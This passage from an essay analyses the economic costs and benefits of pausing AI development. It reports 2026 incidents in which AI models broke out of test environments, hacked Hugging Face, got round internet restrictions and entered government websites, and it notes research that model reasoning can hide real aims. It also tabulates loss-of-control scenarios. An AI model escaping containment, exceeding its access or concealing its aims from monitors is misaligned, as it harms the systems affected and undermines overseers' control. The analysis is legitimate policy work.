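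Senator Sanders replies that public ownership would give people the power to "slow it down". A commission would vote the fund's shares and could block harmful decisions. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, likewise think critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. But by voting to slow AI down, the commission would also be voting to cut the dividend. Sanders's own proposals conflict in the same way, because the pause he wants would reduce the fund's value. Cameron also doubts that the fund could pay such a large dividend without selling shares, and each sale would reduce its voting power.

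Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the industry, for example through Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. Alternatively, the fund could gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of others. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes how Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world. Selling the AI shares would give up the voting power, but the public would keep the money without depending on AI's continued growth.

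### A government that no longer fears a crash

Governments may face moral hazard too. A president who thinks stimulus and rate cuts can contain any crash may see less reason to restrain a boom. This is conjecture, and a simple calculation suggests it is true only under certain conditions.

Call the economic cost of a pause P, and the expected cost of racing on R, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by its size. A government that values the extra safety at S should pause if S is greater than P − R. Now suppose that resilience measures remove a fraction c of the damage in both cases. The government should then pause if

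S > (1 − c) × (P − R).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs 1.5% of GDP (P) and that racing on carries a 30% chance of a crash costing 3%, which is an expected cost (R) of 0.9%. The pause then costs 0.6% of GDP more than racing on, so a government that values the extra safety at 0.5% won't pause. If resilience measures cut both costs by a third, the gap falls to 0.4%, and the same government will pause. If R were greater than P, the government would have an economic reason to pause with or without the measures.

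In this calculation, cushioning discourages a pause only if it softens a crash more than it softens a pause. Halving R to 0.45% while leaving P at 1.5% would widen the gap to 1.05%. Insurance that paid only workers replaced by AI would soften a crash more, as would a rescue fund for AI companies that excluded losses from a pause.

Politicians don't calculate so neatly, and a government that feels safe may stop paying attention. But fear of a crash isn't doing much to slow AI now. David Sacks used that fear as a reason to keep going. In China, Baker reports, an index of AI and technology shares has fallen 40% while Chinese AI kept gaining world market share.

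### Sorting the measures

The same total spending could therefore help or hinder a pause, depending on when it pays out and who receives it.

| When the measure pays | Examples | Likely effect on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| In any downturn | Unemployment insurance, food aid, deposit insurance, aid to states | Makes a pause less frightening, but may slightly weaken support based on job fears |
| Only if AI development stops | Extra benefits that start with the pause, reserved jobs on public building projects | Makes a pause less frightening without softening the effects of racing on |
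| More as AI grows | Public stakes in AI companies, dividends from their profits | Gives voters a reason to oppose a pause |

Interest rate cuts help in any downturn, but they create some moral hazard because they support AI share prices along with everything else. Investors who expect the Fed to cut rates after a fall in share prices may pay more for AI shares now. The Fed can't easily prevent this, so limits on AI debt would be a useful complement to rate cuts.

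Money paid out only if AI development pauses needs to go to workers rather than lenders. Lenders insured by the government against a pause would charge data centre developers less, just as they would if they expected a bailout. These payments would also not help people who lose their jobs in an ordinary crash, so they work better as an addition to unemployment insurance than as a substitute.

About 60% of Americans already own shares, so avoiding public stakes would not remove the link between voters' incomes and AI. But it would keep that link from spreading to the other 40%, who have no investments to lose in a pause.

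## Could a loss-of-control failure cause a downturn by itself?

A loss-of-control failure could cause a downturn by itself, but it would have to be far worse than the failures of 2026, which did little reported economic damage. Even a serious failure might do most of its harm through people's response to it. Customers could stop using AI products, investors could sell AI shares, and a government could order companies to stop with a day's notice.

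### Why refusing to pause carries economic risk

People who oppose a pause on economic grounds tend to compare it with a boom that carries on undisturbed. Supporters can reply with a short argument:

1. As long as companies keep racing, there is some chance of a loss-of-control failure.
2. A serious failure would damage the economy.
3. Refusing to pause therefore does not avoid economic risk.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it leaves open whether continuing to race would be worse for the economy than a pause. That depends on how likely a failure is and how much a pause would reduce the chance. The reduction might be small, because people would go on using existing models, which can also fail, and a country that had not joined the pause could go on training new ones.

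In a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect the chance of a loss-of-control failure to grow: companies and governments have strong incentives to use AI in more important places and to give it more access. Stix and colleagues argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems could do great harm if something triggered it. The trigger could be a system with goals its makers did not intend or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the problem of AI's goals would not remove the danger.

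This argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how likely any particular failure is. It also assumes that people will keep handing over access even after smaller failures have shown that doing so is risky.

The second premise needs more explanation because a failure could damage the economy in several ways. One is an emergency halt, in which a government or company stops AI development or use without preparation after a failure.

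| Route to a downturn | What would go wrong | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to networks and infrastructure | Power, transport or computer systems stop, so firms can't produce | Past outages |
| Disruption of payments and banks | Firms can't pay wages or suppliers, and depositors take fright | A warning from the IMF |
| Loss of trust | Customers drop AI products and investors sell AI shares | Shoppers' behaviour in 2020 |
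| Emergency halt | AI systems or projects stop with no notice | The Boeing 737 MAX |

### What the failures of 2026 cost

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources towards safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims.

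Anthropic and Meta had milder incidents, in which testers accidentally gave a model internet access during a security exercise designed to run without it. The models then treated real computer systems as part of the exercise.

The September failure at OpenAI was harder to blame on an oversight in a test. An agent in a training run got round the company's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Later in October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access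 during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

OpenAI bore most of the visible losses. It lost training time and delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in. These losses matter to the companies, but nothing reported so far is large enough to show up in national statistics.

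It is difficult to tell whether the failures moved share prices. Shares fell on 14 September after Amodei called for a slowdown, not after a failure. The fall on 28 September is better evidence, because it followed news that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations. But *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) also attributes that fall to the war between the United States and Iran, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

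The S&P 500 fell 4.4% after November votes to limit data centres, so investors have so far seemed more afraid of limits on AI than of AI failures. This makes sense for small failures, because the company repairs its test environment and carries on. But failures also make limits more likely, so they can lower share prices even if investors ignore the failures themselves. Sanders and Casar, for example, cited the summer's incidents when they announced their bill.

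### Cato's case against reading too much into them

*Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the most direct reply to people who think the incidents justify a pause. Londoño argues that the Anthropic and Meta incidents were human errors in setting up tests, so it would be unfair to hold back the models because of them. He concedes that the Hugging Face attack was a stronger case of loss of control, since the model did something its testers had not foreseen, but he thinks companies should learn from it and build better test environments.

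He also argues that a pause would help attackers. A well-staffed criminal group could have carried out the same attack with a slightly weaker model, so defenders need the strongest models to find weaknesses before criminals do. If frontier development stopped, criminals would catch up.

Londoño is right that these incidents do not show that models are hostile, but the economic argument doesn't depend on hostility. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity, shops would lose the same sales whether the cause was the system's strange goal or an engineer's carelessness. Blaming human error is also only weakly reassuring when several companies have made similar errors within months.

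He was writing in August, before an OpenAI agent got round restrictions the company had deliberately imposed. That failure makes it harder to blame the problem on tests that accidentally left internet access on. But OpenAI responded much as he recommends, by strengthening the containment and resuming work. If such repairs keep pace with the models, serious failures may stay rare.

His point about defenders is stronger against a pause in one country than against an international one. Defenders could keep using existing models under either, but only an international pause would also hold back the models available to foreign attackers.

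### How bad would a failure have to be?

Stix and colleagues also tried to measure how much harm loss of control could do. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost for. They charted these by severity (how many people a failure harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using cost as a stand-in for both.

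The mildest grade in their taxonomy is a "deviation", which causes limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, an OpenAI shopping agent bought eggs without asking when its user only wanted it to find the cheapest ones. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control causes permanent harm to everyone, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. A $1.4 billion loss is small relative to the American economy, at about 0.004% of GDP.

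At the other end, $555 trillion marks the top of the scale, just above their $543.5 trillion estimate for human extinction. The figure of $624 billion is not the cost of any scenario. It is just the 80 mark on a scale from 0 to 100, which is logarithmic, so that about 6.8 points multiply the cost by ten:

100 × log(624 billion) ÷ log(555 trillion) = 80.

In the IMF's scenario for the end of the AI boom, the United States loses about $510 billion. A loss of that size would score 79, so the 80 mark is a fair guide to where a mild recession would fall on the chart. None of the 12 scenarios is close to it.

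| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario's "billions of dollars" |
| AI email assistant makes people distrust each other | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more American adults had an anxiety disorder |
| AI imposes blackouts to balance the grid | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of US and EU electricity missing for three months |
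| Military AI provokes a US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | Two estimates for a war over Taiwan |
| Security AI locks out its administrators | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US |
| AI helps terrorists to cause a pandemic | $14.4 trillion | The cost of COVID-19 |
| People have to shut down a web of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | World GDP falls 15%, as in 1929–32 |
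| AI releases a far deadlier virus | $120 trillion | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 a life |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | World wealth, averaged with an older estimate |

The costs in the table jump from about $6 billion to more than $2 trillion. The two least costly scenarios would barely affect national output, while most of the others would do worse harm than a recession. The table has no failure costing a few hundred billion dollars, which is the kind that matters most when comparing a failure with a pause. This gap may reflect what writers find interesting more than what is likely.

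Some of the estimates are also very rough. The $13.3 trillion for the security AI is the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The top of this range assumes that the whole country suffers damage equal to 87% of GDP, as Puerto Rico did from Hurricane Maria. But a hurricane destroys houses and roads, which a computer failure would leave standing. The pandemic figure, by contrast, is probably too low, since US agencies usually value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules.

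Stix and colleagues gave severity and persistence the same value in every scenario, so all 12 lie on a diagonal line and the chart's second axis adds no information. Assessing the risk of a recession requires separating the two, because a short interruption usually does much less harm than a long one with the same daily cost.

### Broken networks and frozen payments

Suppose a failure stopped a tenth of the US economy for a week, and nobody made up the lost work afterwards. With GDP at about $34 trillion, the loss would be

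$34 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 52 = about $65 billion,

or 0.2% of a year's GDP. That would be an expensive accident, but not a recession. In practice firms would make up some of the work, as factories do after a snowstorm.

Real outages seem to support this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. American GDP still grew at an annual rate of about 3% that quarter. In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US air traffic system within a week. There was no evidence that AI caused them, so they are not examples of loss of control. The Associated Press did report an indirect link, in that organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can cause faults.

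Damage to infrastructure would have to last for months to cause a recession. In the blackout scenario, Stix and colleagues assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the US and the EU goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by the value of lost load, an estimate of what an interruption costs the people who suffer it, which they take to be $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The American part of their mildest case is

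48.2 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $482 billion,

or about 1.4% of US GDP. The value of lost load includes inconvenience to households as well as lost production, so GDP would fall by less than this. Even so, three months in which one-twentieth of the electricity was missing could plausibly do as much damage as the IMF's scenario.

The calculation also shows why an industry's share of GDP can be a poor guide to the harm its failure would do. Americans pay less than $200 for an average megawatt-hour, so by this estimate, losing one suddenly costs at least 50 times its price. Businesses can mostly still manage without AI for a few days. As they build it into their operations and lay off the people who used to do the work, an interruption will cost them more.

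A failure in the payment system could spread faster, because nearly every business needs to pay and receive money. A three-billion-dollar theft is tiny compared with the trillions that Americans keep in banks, but if customers thought their own balances might be wrong, many would try to withdraw their money at once. Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve help a sound bank that has run short of cash, but they don't help it work out which of its records are correct.

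AI could also disrupt financial markets without a loss of control in the usual sense. In a 2024 speech, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-highest official, warned that AI trading systems might "struggle to respond" to unfamiliar conditions. Many of them could sell risky assets at the same time, which would push prices down and lead to further sales. She also worried that AI forecasting errors could cause large swings in companies' inventories and shortages of critical supplies. Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis* quotes her as saying that AI could turn "an ordinary downturn into a deep and prolonged economic crisis".

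Her warning only partly supports the second premise, because in her account the downturn has already begun for another reason. But it suggests that a failure would be more dangerous in a weak economy.

Damage to networks or payments would also weaken the resilience measures, because unemployment benefits and stimulus payments reach people through government computers and banks. After a pause, those systems would work as well as they usually do, but after a serious failure a state might have the money for laid-off workers and be unable to send it. Backup records and practised manual procedures would then help more than a higher benefit.

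### If customers take fright

Customers might abandon AI after a failure even if no government told them to. The best evidence that fear can do more economic damage than a legal order comes from the first months of COVID-19. University of Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* summarises their work.

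Goolsbee and Syverson compared visits to similar businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where one side had a stay-at-home order and the other did not. People on both sides had read much the same news and had similar reasons to be afraid, so any extra fall in visits on the side with the order was probably due to the order. Comparing the whole country before and after the orders would not have isolated their effect, because visits fell everywhere.

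Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points. On those figures, nearly nine-tenths of the fall would have happened anyway, mostly because people feared infection. They concluded that lifting the orders would do little to revive the economy while people were still afraid.

If people reacted to an AI failure in the same way, the economy could suffer much of the damage a pause would do, even if the government refused to order one. The damage might even be greater, because a pause on training leaves existing models in use, while frightened customers would abandon those models first.

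But the comparison between fear of a virus and fear of AI is weak. Staying home from a crowded restaurant in April 2020 was an effective way to avoid a dangerous disease, whereas deleting a chatbot after hearing about a hacked power station makes no one safer from the next attack. Businesses also buy much of the AI that companies sell, under contracts and for tasks they would struggle to do otherwise, so they can't stop using it as easily as diners can stay home.

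The spending at stake is also smaller than in 2020, when people stayed away from shops, restaurants and hairdressers, which make up a large part of any economy. McCluskey put worldwide AI revenue in 2025 at $350 billion, about 0.3% of world GDP. People who stopped paying for AI would spend some of that money on something else.

A failure could do more harm through investors' reactions than through customers'. If it lowered what investors expected AI to earn over the next twenty years, share prices could fall sharply before many customers had cancelled anything. Households would probably then cut their spending, as they would if a pause had caused the fall. The muted reaction to the incidents of 2026 suggests that a fall that large would take a much worse failure, or one in a product that many people use.

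### An emergency halt

A government that had refused to plan a pause might order one immediately after a serious failure. The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a safety failure in a single product can reduce national output, and most of the expected damage came from stopping production rather than the failure itself.

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019. Kearns (2019) reported in *Boeing 737 Max Grounding May Sway U.S. Economic Indicators* that economists at JPMorgan expected no short-run effect on GDP because Boeing kept building the aircraft. GDP includes goods when a company makes them, so an aircraft parked outside the factory still counted as output.

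In April 2019 Boeing cut production of the 737 MAX from 52 aircraft a month to 42. By December the cut and the halt in deliveries had lowered GDP by about $10 billion, or roughly 0.05%, according to analysts at the research firm IHS Markit. Boeing then announced that it would suspend production, which the analysts estimated could take half a percentage point off growth in the first quarter of 2020 (Axios' *Suspension of 737 MAX production expected to cut economic growth* (2019)).

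Liberty Street Economics' *Firm-Level Shocks and GDP Growth* (2020) sets out the arithmetic behind a similar estimate. At about $130 million each, 52 aircraft a month came to roughly $7 billion, or $21 billion over the quarter. Boeing's usual sales were $25 billion a quarter, so it would lose 84% of them. Its sales had averaged 0.47% of US GDP, which gives

0.0047 × 0.84 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points off growth.

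The calculation uses Boeing's total sales rather than only the value Boeing itself adds, because its suppliers lose orders too. It assumes that all the suppliers are American, which overstates the loss, and it leaves out changes in inventories. The estimate could still be too low if other firms could not easily replace what they lost. Nobody could check the result properly, because COVID-19 reached the United States in the same quarter.

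The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what an emergency halt to existing AI products might do. McCluskey's $350 billion of AI revenue equals about 1% of US GDP, roughly twice Boeing's share. If a halt took half of those products off the market for a quarter, the loss would be

0.0103 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points off growth.

This estimate uses worldwide revenue from 2025, so it overstates the American share but excludes the industry's growth since then. It also leaves out falling share prices, which could easily matter more.

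An AI cutback may do less damage than Boeing's did, because the United States imports much of its AI hardware and foreign suppliers would bear a large part of any cut in orders. Boeing, by contrast, assembled its aircraft in America and had a long chain of American suppliers, yet even it planned to move its workers to other jobs instead of laying them off, according to CNN (2019).

Other differences make AI look more dangerous. Boeing could store unsold aircraft and deliver them later, so economists thought they might treat the production halt as a one-off if it ended soon. An AI company can't store a day's unsold service. Airlines could also fly other aircraft, because the fault was in one design. If regulators decided that a fault was common to all advanced models, customers would have no safe model to switch to. Regulators could conceivably decide this after a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic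 and Meta all reported that their models had accessed systems they should have left alone.

Aviation regulators already had the power to ground an aircraft and years of experience in deciding when it could fly again. The United States has no federal law specifically on AI safety, so federal officials would have to improvise a way to impose a halt and a way to decide when to lift it. Investors might then not know how long a halt would last or what a company had to do to end it.

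An emergency halt would probably also be wider than a planned pause. OpenAI's halt in September stopped evaluation and tool use as well as training, and a frightened government might withdraw products already on sale until it knew which were safe. One of the costliest scenarios in Stix and colleagues' estimates involves a similarly broad shutdown. In that scenario, people have become so dependent on a web of automated companies that physically shutting it down brings "decades of economic dislocation", and this is the better of the scenario's two endings.

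An eleven-day halt at one company did no visible harm to the wider economy, which suggests that a short halt would do little economic damage if existing products stay in use. A longer, unplanned halt at every company would cause most of the losses of a planned pause, but contractors would have no time to finish buildings, lenders would have no time to renegotiate loans, and Congress might not yet have agreed on benefits. Lawmakers could reduce the delay in benefits by writing any extra unemployment benefits in advance to start when the government stops AI training or use for any reason, including an accident.

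## Does the risk of such a failure justify the cost of a pause?

On economic grounds alone, a pause is worth its cost only if it would make a very large failure considerably less likely. The case for a pause is much stronger if a failure could kill many people, but a fair comparison would also include the lives that better AI might save.

### The economic comparison

The comparison needs five quantities:

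- C is the output lost to a planned pause.
- b is the share of that loss that resilience measures prevent.
- F is the net cost of the measures themselves.
- L is the output lost in a failure.
- d is the amount by which the pause cuts the probability of the failure.

The pause pays for itself if

d × L > (1 − b) × C + F.

The left side is the expected loss that the pause avoids, and the right side is the cost of the pause after cushioning. The term d is the probability of a failure without a pause minus the probability with one. If those probabilities are 12% and 8%, d is 4 percentage points.

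In the table, C is $510 billion, the loss used earlier to estimate the size of a stimulus. The last column assumes that resilience measures prevent half of this loss and have no net cost.

| Loss from the failure | Cut in probability needed, no measures | Cut needed if measures halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion (a tenth of the economy stops for a week) | Impossible | Impossible |
| $624 billion (somewhat worse than a mild recession) | 82 points | 41 points |
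| $3.4 trillion (a tenth of a year's GDP) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| $34 trillion (a whole year's GDP) | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |

The economic damage from failures like those of 2026 therefore can't justify a pause. Even a failure as costly as a recession would justify a pause only if the failure were nearly certain without the pause and unlikely with it. The economic argument for a pause becomes persuasive only for failures several times worse than a recession.

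The 7.5 points in the third row is also somewhat too low, because F would not be zero. Replacing half of the lost output would take about $320 billion of stimulus, half the sum estimated earlier. Most of that is not a cost to the country, because it moves from taxpayers to other people. But the taxes that repay it would discourage some work and investment. If that lost the economy 25 cents per dollar of stimulus, F would be $80 billion, and the pause would have to cut the probability by about 10 points.

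The same measures could also reduce the loss from a failure. If they halved that loss as well as the loss from a pause, the threshold would go back up to 15 points. They would probably help less after a failure that disrupted payments, so the true threshold is likely to be between the lower figure and 15 points.

### Counting lives

Lost output is a poor measure of a disaster that kills people. COVID-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans. At the usual official value of $10 million a life, a failure that killed as many would cost $13 trillion in lives alone, and a pause would need to cut its probability by about 4 points. If the failure killed all 340 million Americans, the cut needed would be tiny:

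$510 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) = 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points.

The pause would cost each American $1,500. At a value of $10 million per life, that is a fair price for reducing one's own risk of death by about one chance in 6,700.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

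In his model, people choose how much to spend each year for a decade to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline risk is 1%, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. On those assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing for future generations.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing. He gives a rough test for when spending is worthwhile. Multiply the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake in years of GDP. Some spending is justified if the result exceeds 1. In the baseline it is

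0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. So a high value of life can't by itself justify a costly precaution if the risk is very small or the precaution barely reduces it.

These results concern spending on safety, and a pause is a different kind of precaution. It would cost about 1.5% of GDP in its first year, far less than Jones's baseline, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A senator therefore doesn't have to persuade voters to make extreme sacrifices for people thousands of years from now.

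### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), is less favourable to caution. It assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. On those assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is 10. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

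How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. If it does so slowly (economists call this log utility), the value of life also rises slowly, and consumption would have to grow 55-fold. That would take 40 years and involve a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a stronger and, Jones thinks, more plausible decline, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when

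c = 11 ÷ 7 = 1.57.

People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and after running a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is only 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In a second model, all of the risk comes when people first use the technology. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

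| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI only raises growth | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Higher incomes alone justify only a small risk, unless people still value extra consumption almost as much once they are rich. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another. The economic case against a pause is therefore weaker than the medical one, at least for anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases.

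But the model compares using AI at once with never using it, so it doesn't evaluate a pause. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

### Postponed risk, foreign rivals and lost benefits

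A pause may only postpone a failure. Suppose the next generation of models has a 10% chance of causing a serious failure whenever companies build it. If researchers learn nothing during a two-year pause, the chance is still 10% when training resumes, and d is zero. If they cut the risk by a fifth each year, it falls to 6.4%:

0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

That makes d 3.6 points. With C still at $510 billion, the failure would have to cost more than $14 trillion to justify the pause economically. If half the danger came from countries that kept training, d would fall to 1.8 points and the loss needed to justify the pause would double to $28 trillion. Resilience measures do little to raise d, which depends on who joins the pause and how well researchers use the time.

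A pause would also delay the benefits of better AI, which unemployment payments cannot replace. Under the Goldman Sachs forecast discussed earlier, a one-year delay could leave output about 1% lower. If that gap lasted for a decade, the total loss would be roughly $3.4 trillion, nearly seven times the cost of the downturn. Under Acemoglu's forecast of 0.15 percentage points, the loss would be about $510 billion.

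| Cost counted | Total cost of the pause | Cut needed for a $3.4 trillion failure |
|---|---|---|
| Downturn only | $0.5 trillion | 15 points |
| Downturn and Acemoglu's lost gains | $1.0 trillion | 30 points |
| Downturn and Goldman Sachs's lost gains | $3.9 trillion | Impossible |

So if the optimists are right about AI, most of the cost of a pause is lost progress, and cushioning the downturn would not reduce that loss. The last row probably overstates the cost, since firms could spend the pause learning to use existing models, and progress might partly catch up afterwards.

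*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives another reason to expect smaller losses from a short delay. Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do, hold back the gains from automation. According to a formula in the article's Chinese translation, if machines did an unlimited amount of the work that makes up a share s of the economy, output would rise only to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its original level. For a tenth of the economy, the gain is 11%. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws the same lesson from the article, even though Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly.

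Weak links could also make a failure more damaging, because breaking one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. Jones's example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system. This is misuse rather than loss of control, but an AI system acting on its own could do the same damage. Both effects favour a pause, because one lowers the cost of delay and the other increases the damage from a failure. Jones has been on leave as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, although Anthropic approached him only after he had finished the article.

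### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made many people worry about AI in the first place. He now argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

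(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

These figures, too, compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also models how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. In his simplest version, if researchers cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, people should wait until it falls to about 19%. This takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. So even a model focused on the harms of delay can support a long pause if the initial risk is high enough.

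Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development, once companies have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a pause now might come too early, and people who found it pointless might refuse a later one. Supporters of a pause now can answer that this objection was stronger in 2023, because today's models have already broken out of test environments and researchers have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study.

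Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could do harm. Training might move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries, a temporary ban might become permanent, and better chips might allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended. A pause might also cause a recession, which he worries could make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources and so increase conflict.

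Critics reply that several of these problems come from a badly designed pause. A treaty that lets countries train in secret, for example, needs proper verification. This is a fair answer to some of the problems, but a government can't simply choose to have a perfect treaty. The worry about better chips also applies to most current proposals, because they leave chip development legal.

Critics have also dismissed the point about recession because the world was prosperous before advanced AI, but people who lose their jobs compare their lives with the year before. A better reply is that the likely downturn is fairly mild. A rise in unemployment of about 0.75 percentage points seems too small to cause much conflict, though a credit crisis might. If Bostrom is right that a recession could lead to conflict, the case for resilience measures is stronger, because preventing a deep recession would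 protect peace as well as incomes.

Some of the criticism is moral. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one critic feared that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration, even though its calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining only one moral view, which counts the interests of people already alive, and that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. According to the paper, its results also do not by themselves support any particular policy. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should accept a much lower risk than 97%, because those generations would lose everything to extinction and little to a delay of a few years.

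### Why voters might not reward a good decision

Even a pause that was clearly worth its cost could lose a politician votes. It would begin on a known date, and soon afterwards share prices would fall and contractors would lay people off. If the pause worked, the failure it was meant to prevent would not happen, and critics could say that the danger had never been real.

Governments face the same problem with floods and hurricanes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every American county. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and hurricane planning, and measured how each county's vote changed as spending there changed, after removing national swings.

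Voters rewarded spending on relief but not on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians seem to have responded to this incentive. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

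Relief paid to individuals won votes, but relief spent on public purposes such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't establish whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

Other researchers are more hopeful about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who conclude that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, since people can support a policy without basing their vote on it. The AI polls described earlier show a similar gap between what voters support and what they care most about.

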